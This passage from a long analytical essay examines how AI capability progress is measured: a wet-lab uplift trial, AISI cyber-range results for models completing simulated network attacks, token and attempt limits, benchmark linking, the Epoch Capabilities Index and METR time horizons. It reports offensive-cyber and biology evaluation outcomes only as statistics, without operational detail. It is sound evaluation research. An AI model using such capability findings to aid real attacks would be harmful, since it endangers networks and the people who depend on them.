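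The pooled estimate is a composite, and it can hide a bottleneck. For the three core tasks together, the statistical model estimates a ratio of 1.32, although the raw ratio is 0.79. The estimate is higher because the model also uses results from the tasks where AI seemed to help. That is reasonable if AI helps about equally with every task, but the participants' chat logs suggest that it didn't. The AI models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often got the sequences and materials for assembling DNA wrong.

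### Why the trial's results point both ways

The share of people who complete all the core tasks depends on whether the same people succeed at each one. Participants had to succeed with cells before attempting virus production, so completing the core tasks meant succeeding at both DNA assembly and virus production. If success at these two tasks had been independent, about 2.2% of the internet group and 2.8% of the AI group would have completed all the core tasks, and AI would have looked mildly helpful.

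More people produced a virus in the AI group (fourteen) than in the internet group (nine), but fewer of them had also assembled the DNA (four compared with five). With numbers this small, the difference may be due to chance. If one more person in the AI group had done both, the two groups would have been almost equal, and two more would have put the AI group ahead.

The marking rule also changes which group did better at assembling DNA. Full success required two perfect products, and the internet group did slightly better by that standard. Partial credit required only one product with few errors, and there the AI group led 28.6% to 23.7%.

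Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final step of assembling DNA. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. In a statistical analysis that accounted for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

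Partial credit also had problems. In the AI group, fourteen people met the final standard for virus production but only ten met the supposedly easier milestone, because the two standards measured different things. Hong and colleagues had also lowered the final standard to a fifth of its original level because of limits on the materials they supplied. They made this change after the laboratory work ended but before learning who had used AI, so it should not have favoured either group.

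So few people completed the core tasks that the trial had little chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and skilled forecasters, surveyed separately, had predicted 12% and 27%. Much of the planning error came from DNA assembly, where the plan assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would succeed, but only 18.4% did.

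Because completion turned out to be so rare, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A 90% chance of detecting it would have required more than 400 people in each group, by a standard approximation. The main result is therefore good evidence against the very large effect the planners expected, but weak evidence against a smaller effect that would still matter.

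The trial can't show whether AI's usefulness to novices jumped, because it has no comparison with earlier models. The models that participants could use included OpenAI's o3, which, as described earlier, matched top virologists on a written test years before most forecasters expected. But access to AI produced at most a modest gain in the laboratory, where both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

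A jump in completion could still come from progress on a single task. If a later model enabled everyone in the AI group to assemble the DNA and changed nothing else, completion would more than triple, from 5.2% to 18.2%, which is the group's success rate at virus production. The average of the three core success rates would increase less than twofold.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Hong and colleagues tested the stages separately, so participants never had to carry the product of one task into the next. A model in AISI's cyber ranges does have to build on its own earlier work, because each step depends on access gained earlier. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

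AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. AISI later tested GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. The runs had a limit of 100 million tokens.

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
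| GPT-5.5 | — | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | — | 6 of 10 |

The rise in complete attacks looks abrupt, from zero for every model until April 2026 to three and six out of ten within weeks. The rise in the average number of steps completed looks much steadier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that Opus 4.5, from November 2025, got about as far as GLM-5.2, which stalled at around step 11. If Opus 4.5 averaged roughly 11 steps, then Opus 4.6 gained about five and Mythos Preview about six. The second gain took about two months instead of three, so monthly progress was somewhat faster, but the step counts show no jump like the one in complete attacks.

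The average hides a split between runs, though. Ten runs averaging 22 steps make about 220 steps in total. The three complete attacks account for 96 of them, so the other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of the gain therefore came from the three runs that got past whatever stopped the others. Zhao and colleagues found a similar split between training runs, where hardly any run was near the average.

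Ten runs per model is also a small sample. If Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview were equally good, and three of their twenty runs succeeded, all three successes would come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The newer version's six successes are much stronger evidence, since chance would produce a result that lopsided only about one time in 200. The models did improve, but counting only complete attacks makes the improvement look more sudden than counting steps does. If an attacker needs control of the whole network, the number of complete attacks is still the better measure of danger for a defender.

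A score of zero on a whole attack doesn't show which skill is missing. The first version of Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which ends with an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned that this did not prove the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck earlier, in the ordinary computer network. The newer version solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

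The same problem makes the December 2026 results hard to interpret. Both GPT-6 models solved the Zero Energy range, which GPT-5.6 Sol never solved. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI didn't deliberately plant a route through it, so solving it is better evidence of danger to real networks. However, the solve counts still don't measure how much the underlying skill changed.

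### How fast the length of cyber tasks is growing

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year. Its previous estimate was a doubling every eight months, which is less than a threefold increase each year. AISI found that leaving out any single model changes the newer estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

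Other groups have found similar rates. Lyptus Research, which timed ten security professionals on cyber tasks, estimated a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Its estimate for the period since 2019 is 9.8 months. For software tasks, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research non-profit. Adding Mythos Preview shortens the software doubling time only to 4 months, but the model was far above the earlier trend on AISI's own cyber tasks.

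The tests were too easy to show how far above. The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. AISI calls the results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 "some of the largest jumps" it has seen in cyber capability.

Success rates by difficulty level also show fast progress, but they measure it coarsely. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models went from completing just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 to 50% at the time of the report. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview completed 73%. However, only eight of the 70 tasks that AISI uses for historical comparisons are at expert level. A model that learns to reliably solve one more of those eight gains 12.5 points on its expert-level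 score, so even steady learning would raise the score in large steps.

### More attempts and more computing power

A cyber score can also rise because the evaluator lets the model do more work. AISI and the security company Irregular studied this by giving models much higher token limits than usual. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

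AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If each doubling of the token limit adds the same amount, it adds about 5.4 percentage points. If a policy required new safeguards at a success rate of 20%, the model would be below the threshold with 10 million tokens, at about 17%, and above it with 20 million, at about 23%. An evaluator who raised the token limit between two tests could therefore report that the model had become dangerous even though the model was the same.

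Newer models make better use of large token budgets, so the token limit also affects how sudden progress looks. For example, suppose that an old model scores 20% and a new one 30% with 2.5 million tokens, and that each doubling adds two points for the old model and five for the new one. With 40 million tokens they would score 28% and 50%, so the gap would grow from 10 points to 22. AISI keeps the limit at 2.5 million when it estimates time horizons, because without a limit the latest models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. The limit makes it possible to compare models, but the results understate what recent ones can do, and perhaps how quickly they improved.

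The higher token limits are more realistic for judging the threat from attackers, because few criminals would find the cost an obstacle. An attempt with up to 50 million tokens cost AISI about \$10 on average and never more than \$60. At list prices, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost roughly \$85 with Opus 4.6 and \$1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model that anyone can download.

The number of attempts allowed has a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that this number varies. Most give the success rate for one attempt, but an Anthropic benchmark based on financial software allows eight, an OpenAI set of hacking challenges allows twelve, and OpenAI's cyber ranges allow sixteen.

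If attempts are independent, a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in sixteen attempts. At 20% per attempt, the chance is 97%. Scores on a benchmark that allows sixteen attempts therefore surge while the model is still unreliable, then have almost no room to rise. If the benchmark allowed only one attempt, most of the improvement would appear later. The difference between the two scores is smaller when a model fails the same task for the same reason every time.

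Irregular suggests reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each run costs \$85 and three in ten succeed, a success costs about \$283. This combines the success rate and the amount of computing in one figure that would matter to an attacker. The cost per success is high at very low token budgets because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when extra tokens only prolong attempts that would fail anyway. The measure is undefined for a model that never succeeds, so it can't be used to anticipate the first success.

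### Mythos Preview on narrow and broad measures

Mythos Preview is the best case for checking whether a broad composite hides a jump in a dangerous skill, because several groups measured both the model's composite score and the skill itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes "a striking leap" in benchmark scores over Opus 4.6, with gains above the earlier trend. It cites the model's cyber abilities as the main reason Anthropic did not release the model generally.

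Epoch AI combined its cyber benchmarks into a single score, using a version of the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

The model was also well ahead on the general index, which covers many kinds of ability. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay about that index, looks at Anthropic's pace in particular. Its title puts two months of Anthropic's progress at more than eight months' worth, and its opening puts it at half a year's. By these estimates, the model was four to six months or more ahead of schedule. The comparison with the cyber composite is rough, because Epoch AI looks at the whole field's pace. Still, the lead on the general index is within the range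 for cyber, so combining many abilities into one score did not hide the jump.

The composite score would have hidden a jump in cyber skill alone, as a composite with a small weight on skill D does in the invented table, but Mythos Preview improved at many things together. R&D World's *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons* (2026) found that the model's median lead was 13.1 points on the benchmarks where it came first. Those comparisons are with the best competing model, so they show how broad the model's strength was but not how much it improved on Opus 4.6.

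Anthropic also used its own version of the general index to compare the recent rate of improvement with the earlier one. *Overview*, an online summary of the system card, reports that the rate increased by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the earlier period ends. A single very strong model at the end of a series can make a fitted line much steeper, so this ratio is evidence that something unusual happened but cannot establish a lasting change in the trend.

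Anthropic attributes the gains to human research advances rather than to AI speeding up the company's research, but it is less confident in this conclusion than it was for any earlier model. A larger model could also explain the gains, since greater size could improve many abilities at once. A better training method could do the same, and separating the two explanations would require models that differ only in size or only in training method.

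Catching up with competitors is a weaker explanation. It could explain why a company improved faster than its own earlier trend, but a company that is only catching up should not end up ahead on nearly every benchmark or push the field's leading edge seven months ahead of trend on cyber.

A new ability to work through long tasks fits the cyber results better. AISI described "continued improvement" on challenges that test one skill at a time and "significant improvement" on multi-step attacks, as one would expect if the model had become better at planning and recovering from mistakes. The open-weight models show a similar difference between the two types of test. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the leading models on the single-skill tasks and nearly seven months behind on The Last Ones. But AISI cautions that an attack may stall because the model has too little cyber skill or because it can't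 sustain a long plan. The step counts alone don't show how much of the gain came from improvement in each.

Some people missed the jump because they relied on saturated tests, on which the best models already score near the maximum. GPT-5.5 seemed about as good as Mythos Preview on the cyber benchmarks available in April, partly because neither model could score much higher. Some comparisons also used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Newer, harder benchmarks later showed a wide gap between the models in the ability to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The older narrow tests had hidden this jump, and Epoch AI could see it in its composite only after adding the harder ones.

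The cyber composite may understate the jump because it leaves out results from Cooling Tower, one of AISI's ranges. Epoch AI scores these ranges by the average share of steps completed, and AISI had not published that average for Cooling Tower. The newer Mythos Preview completed the full attack on that range three times, and no other model completed it at all, but this does not raise the model's score.

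The evidence is much less clear for finding unknown flaws than for exploiting known ones. The best models had already saturated every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding unknown flaws, so it looked at the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations that had used Mythos Preview to check their software. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

That spike coincided with a large increase in effort. Anthropic had committed up to \$100 million in credits for organisations to search their own code with Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had.

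Results from one piece of software that people had already searched thoroughly can't show how well the model does on other software. A count of recorded flaws reflects both the model's skill and the money spent using it. To find out whether the ability to discover flaws jumped, evaluators would have to give old and new models the same unexamined code and the same budget.

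## Joining old tests to new ones and choosing the unit

Most AI benchmarks saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so tracking progress over a longer period requires joining old tests to new ones. Whoever joins them must decide how much progress on the new test equals a given amount on the old one, and a wrong decision can create a false jump in the combined score or hide a real one.

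### Chain-linking

Price statisticians have the same difficulty, because shops stop selling old goods and start selling new ones. Their usual solution is chain-linking. They compare each period only with the one before it, using goods on sale in both, and then multiply the results:

$$P_{0,T} = P_{0,1} \times P_{1,2} \times \cdots \times P_{T-1,T}$$

If prices rise by 10% in the first year and 20% in the second, the chained index rises by 32%, even if no single good was on sale throughout.

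An AI evaluator can link two tests in a similar way, through a model that takes both. Suppose the evaluator of the five invented models starts with the test for skill A and later switches to the test for skill D. M3 scores .70 on the old test and .15 on the new one, so using M3 as the link means multiplying later scores on the new test by .70/.15, or 4.7. M4 scores .80 on the old test and .70 on the new one, so using M4 instead gives a multiplier of .80/.70, or 1.14.

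| Link | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | .50 | .60 | .70 | 3.27 | 3.73 |
| M4 | .50 | .60 | .70 | .80 | .91 |

The first series has an enormous jump at M4 and the second has none, because they use different tests to measure the change from M3 to M4. Real evaluators would rarely switch to testing a completely different skill, but new tests often cover a somewhat different mix of skills.

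Chained indexes can also drift. Suppose bread and rice each cost 1, and a household buys 10 of each. Bread then goes on sale at half price for a month, and the household buys 20 loaves and the same amount of rice. The month after, bread costs 1 again. A chained Laspeyres index, which always uses the previous month's basket, falls to .75 during the sale. The sale month's basket cost 20 at sale prices and costs 30 at normal ones, so the index then rises by half, to 1.125. Every price is back where it started, yet the index shows inflation of 12.5%.

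Statisticians can notice drift in a chained price index when prices return to an earlier level but the index does not. AI scores seldom fall, so similar errors could build up in a chained AI index without anyone noticing. An evaluator could check by comparing the first and last models directly on the same tasks. After a few years, though, it is hard to find tasks that the old model sometimes passes and the new one sometimes fails.

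A third difficulty is the new-goods problem. A new product has no price in the period before it appeared, so a chained index usually adds it one period late and misses what buyers gained from its arrival. The economist John Hicks proposed filling in the missing price with the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the product, but that price is very hard to estimate.

The same delay can hide an important jump in a dangerous ability. Suppose nobody tests skill D until M4 turns out to be surprisingly good at it. The first four models average .40, .50, .60 and .70 on A, B and C. Once the evaluator adds D, the four-skill average is .70 for M4 and .80 for M5. Both averages are .70 at M4, so they join without adjustment and form a straight line. The series never shows D's leap from .15 to .70, because D was first tested after the leap.

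AI evaluators have a better remedy than Hicks did, since they can run the new test on old models. Doing so would recover both D's earlier scores of .05, .10 and .15 and the jump. This works only if the old models are still available and the new test is easy enough that their scores differ.

METR (2026) did something like this when it replaced version 1.0 of its set of software tasks with version 1.1 and re-estimated older models' time horizons. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth per year from tenfold to seventeenfold. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The two versions' agreement on the general trend is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because they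 share many tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 170 tasks in the first version and 228 in the second, with 155 in both.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does not depend on one linking model. It uses every model that has taken several benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method and applied it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They adapted it from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. The formula is

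$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big) \qquad\qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's discrimination, which Epoch AI calls its slope. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the discrimination is 1, a model should score 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above.

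Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two real benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the current scale.

| | WeirdML (slope .08) | ARC-AGI (slope .21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The same ten-point gain in capability raises the score by 20 points on WeirdML and by 47 on ARC-AGI. Progress would look much more sudden to someone who followed only ARC-AGI.

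Models tested on more than one benchmark put all the benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. Models P and Q score 73% and 88% on it, so their capabilities are 1 and 2. They score 27% and 50% on a new benchmark, which correspond to −1 and 0 on the S-shaped curve. A one-unit increase in capability therefore moves a model one unit along the curve, so the new benchmark's discrimination is also 1. Its difficulty is 2, the same as Q's capability, because Q scores exactly half. A third model tested only on the new benchmark that scores 73% must have a capability of 3.

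If P had scored 12% instead of 27%, the same reasoning would give the new benchmark a discrimination of 2. With only one overlapping model, we could not have told these cases apart, because each new benchmark has two unknowns, its difficulty and its discrimination. In practice, Epoch AI estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and discrimination at once, choosing the values that best fit the whole table of scores.

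Even a perfect table of benchmark scores would not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves every predicted score the same, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore gave the commonsense benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

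### What regularising the slopes does

A benchmark with only a few results can easily get an extreme slope by chance. Index builders prevent this with regularisation, a penalty or starting assumption that pulls estimates towards ordinary values. In the earlier version of the index, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the fit minimised

$$\sum (\text{predicted} - \text{observed})^2 + \frac{0.1}{M+2B-2}\left(\sum_b \big(\alpha_b^2 + D_b^2\big) + \sum_m C_m^2\right)$$

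where $M$ is the number of models and $B$ the number of benchmarks. The first part rewards accurate predictions and the second discourages large values. With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, raising one slope from 1 to 2 costs about as much as mispredicting one score by 3.4 percentage points. Dozens of results would easily outweigh that, but two or three might not.

The current version instead starts by assuming that slopes cluster around a typical value, and estimates from the data how widely they vary. This avoids pulling every slope towards zero, but it still makes a new benchmark with few results look more typical than it may be.

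Understating the slopes of new benchmarks exaggerates recent progress. If a model moves two units along a benchmark's curve and the benchmark's true slope is 2, the model's capability rose by 1. If regularisation has reduced the estimated slope to 1.5, the index shows a rise of 1.33 instead.

Ho and colleagues think the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score near zero on them, where the curve is flat. They also point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would give it roughly double the weight. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it.

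A single score also can't show that a model is better at some kinds of task than others. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, but scales them all to rise at the same long-term pace as the general index. As a result, the cybersecurity score can't show whether cyber ability has been improving faster than general ability for years, though it can show a single jump, as it did for Mythos Preview.

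### A steeper test can look like faster progress

Suppose the best model's ability rises by 1 every year. Evaluators use an old test with difficulty 1 and discrimination 1 until it starts to saturate, then switch to a new test with difficulty 3 and discrimination 2. An analyst assumes that the new test also has discrimination 1 and links the two tests using the year-2 model, which has taken both.

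| Year | True ability | Old test | New test | Ability the analyst infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 27% | | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 73% | 12% | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | | 50% | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | | 88% | 6 |

The analyst concludes that progress doubled in speed after year 2, because each step along the new test's curve is 2 units and the analyst treats those as units of ability.

Running the new test on the year-1 model would, in principle, reveal the mistake. That model should score 1.8%, which corresponds to −4 on the curve, compared with −2 for the year-2 model. But if the test has 100 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 points, and scores one standard error above or below 1.8% would give a discrimination from about 1.5 to 3.3. Measuring a new test's discrimination requires old models, but they score so low on it that their results provide little information.

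Newer tests are likely to be steeper because they tend to use longer tasks. In the earlier ten-step calculation, raising accuracy per step from .70 to .90 increases the number of successes per failure about fourfold on a single step and eighteenfold on the whole job. On the scale that item response theory uses, the ten-step job discriminates 2.2 times as sharply as a single step. An analyst who moved from short tasks to long ones without allowing for this would see an acceleration like the one in the table.

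Analysts sometimes have to assume a slope. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended time horizons to areas such as self-driving and scientific questions, and assumed an average slope of about 0.6 where only a benchmark's overall score was available. The resulting estimates are useful for rough comparisons between fields, but an apparent change of pace in one field could easily come from the assumed slope.

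### The argument that AI capability has no good y-axis

In the worked example, true ability is known to rise by 1 a year. But in 2026, critics argued that real AI capability has no good y-axis, meaning no interval scale of the kind described earlier. If they are right, scores can usually rank models but can't show that progress has sped up or slowed down.

On their account, the ECI's equal intervals come from the assumed curve. The logistic curve counts a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 73% to 88% as one unit each. A Cauchy curve, which is also S-shaped but approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly, makes the second rise 1.9 times as large as the first. A curve based on the normal distribution makes it 0.9 times as large. All three put the scores in the same order, and benchmark results are too noisy to settle which curve is right.

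Even the critics don't think the choice of curve changes the overall picture much. ECI scores correlate at about .97 with the models' rank order, so graphs of the two look similar. But as with different weights, they may still disagree about any single step.

They place more emphasis on how people design tests around current models. A benchmark can't separate models that all score 0% or all score 100%, so designers look for tasks that distinguish the best current ones. The fitted slopes of benchmarks released since the start of 2024 average about 1.5 times those of earlier benchmarks, or about twice those slopes without the penalty on large slopes. Many of the newer tests also concentrate on mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, which suit the reasoning models that arrived at about the same time. Some of the apparent acceleration could therefore come from testing models on what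 they had just become good at.

The ECI estimates each test's slope and allows for it, so a steeper test distorts the index only if the fit gets its slope wrong. If new tests are twice as steep as old ones but the fit makes them only 1.5 times as steep, recent progress looks a third faster than it was. That alone would be too little to explain the near-doubling of pace that the index shows around 2024, though a shift towards tests that favour reasoning models could add to the distortion.

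A stricter method, the Rasch model, is the simplest form of item response theory and assumes that every question has the same discrimination. One more unit of ability then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 on every question, so equal intervals have a definite meaning. But evaluators would have to find questions that discriminate equally, and the scale would still measure success at answering those questions, which may not rise at the same rate as the ability to do useful or dangerous work. Methods that allow each question its own curve fit the data more easily but can only rank the AI models.

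In its *FAQ*, Epoch AI defends the ECI as a linear scale on which a ten-point rise is, in theory, equally "impressive" at any level. It maintains that a change in the index's slope indicates faster or slower progress, but accepts that absolute values mean nothing and that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. At the index's launch, for instance, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

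Ho and colleagues add that their rankings match users' experience and that the single number predicts results well. It explained an average of 81% of the variation across benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. They call the assumption of a single capability a simplification, chosen to see whether the simplest method would work.

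This evidence is good support for the claims that models differ along one main dimension and that the ECI puts them roughly in the right order, but it is much weaker support for treating changes in the slope of the ECI trend as meaningful. A different curve could predict the scores almost as well while making recent steps larger or smaller, and there is no independent definition of "impressive" to settle which curve is right. Epoch AI's claim that a steeper line means faster progress is best understood as conditional on the logistic curve holding for every benchmark and the benchmark slopes being accurate.

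### How METR fits time horizons

METR measures progress in a more familiar unit, human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* outlines the procedure. METR first pays software engineers to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks it had too few valid attempts and used an expert's estimate. Each AI model then tries each task, typically eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve for each model:

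$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the ECI formula with $\log h$ as the capability and $\log t$ as the difficulty. Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from how AI models do on it, whereas METR assumes that difficulty follows the logarithm of human time. That assumption lets METR report capability in minutes.

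The same curve gives a time horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$, so if $\beta$ is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. Both horizons come from the same curve, and METR (2026) points out that because this curve has only two adjustable numbers, an improvement on tasks that a model rarely completes can lower its 80% horizon.

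A model's time horizon can fall even when its results improve. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) edited the results for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and so dropped to 50% at a shorter task length.

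A likely explanation is that the short and long tasks discriminate differently. METR's set combines very short software actions with longer projects, and one curve has to fit both. This creates the same problem as joining separate tests, even though the tasks appear to form a single benchmark. It also means that the 50% horizon does not always rank models correctly, which is a more basic flaw than uneven intervals.

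METR found that giving every model the same slope predicted results on unseen tasks better than giving each model its own. A shared slope should also remove most of the paradox, because two models' curves then cannot cross.

Until March 2026, METR's fit included a regularisation penalty on steep slopes, which METR later judged a mistake. The penalty tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so it exaggerated growth. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling.

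### Minutes or doublings

The choice between minutes and doublings affects how large a jump looks more than any of these corrections do. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. That gain of 426 minutes is larger than the total gain from all earlier AI development, up to and including Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the gain was about 1.3, compared with about 6.2 from GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes, to Opus 4.5.

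Measuring progress by the share of METR's tasks that a model completes gives a similar result to counting doublings of the time horizon. One doubling corresponds to about six percentage points, so the step to Opus 4.6 is roughly eight points.

The six-point figure follows largely from how METR spaced its tasks. They range in length from about one second to just under 30 hours, which is nearly 17 doublings. If the tasks are spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, a model that doubles its horizon passes about one seventeenth more of the tasks, or 6%. Steady gains in raw score are therefore the same result as exponential growth in the horizon measured in minutes.

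Critics of AI scales suggest that the exponential growth in time horizons may reflect human working time more than AI. Psychologists find that the time people take on a task tends to rise exponentially with its difficulty, and that a less able person takes a roughly constant multiple of a more able person's time. If so, a model whose ability improves steadily will show exponentially growing horizons. Some problems might take a schoolchild thousands of times longer than a mathematics graduate student, but few people would say the graduate student is thousands of times better at mathematics.

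Minutes may still be the right unit for some purposes. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can take on jobs twice as long may be worth much more to them. An attacker may care whether a model can finish a job that would take an expert 20 hours, whatever that implies about its underlying ability. But the choice of unit needs a practical reason like these. A graph in minutes and a graph in doublings are both accurate, and neither shows on its own whether AI capability is growing exponentially.

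Near the top of METR's range, the lack of long tasks matters more than the choice of unit. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. If Opus 4.5's estimate is exactly right, the gain was between an eighth of a doubling and nearly four doublings. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published cuts the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 431 minutes, mainly because the model did unusually well on a handful of them. The gain over Opus 4.5 would then be about half a doubling, and the claim that it exceeded all previous progress would be false even when measured in minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, so the drop may only show how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

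### How well human time measures difficulty

METR's unit works only if human time is a good guide to how hard AI models find a task, and overall it is. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated difficulty purely from AI results on METR's tasks and found that the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation in those estimates. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.3 times as much human time.

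A good overall fit between task time and difficulty can hide a range where the two are only weakly related. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated the shape of the relationship from the data instead of assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was only slightly harder for AI models than a two-minute one.

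Equal multiples of time therefore represent unequal gains in ability. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's graph. A small improvement could move a model across most of the flat stretch and add more than three doublings. At METR's estimate of 89 days per doubling, that would look like ten months of progress.

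Both of Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models predicted unseen results better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures, although some of the differences were small. The improvement came mostly from AI models of the GPT-4 era, with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the methods give nearly the same results.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the estimated abilities without converting them to minutes. After they chose a convenient zero and unit, the result matched METR's graph almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected time horizons did. METR's line may therefore show ability better than it shows time. This supports the trend, if one accepts the logistic curve, but makes the labels in minutes less trustworthy. It also gives no assurance about longer tasks, where Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could flatten or steepen, producing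 a false jump or a false slowdown.

Measurement error in the human times is a separate problem. METR calculated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated how this error affects the time horizons. METR normally ignores failed human attempts, and counting them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting Opus 4.6's anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

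The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the whole line moves up or down on a logarithmic graph without changing its slope. Only an error that varies with task length changes the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have caused such an error by giving harder tasks to stronger engineers, who finish faster, and the public data can't rule this out. If this makes a true tenfold difference in length look only eightfold, the real doubling time is about 10% shorter than the measured one.

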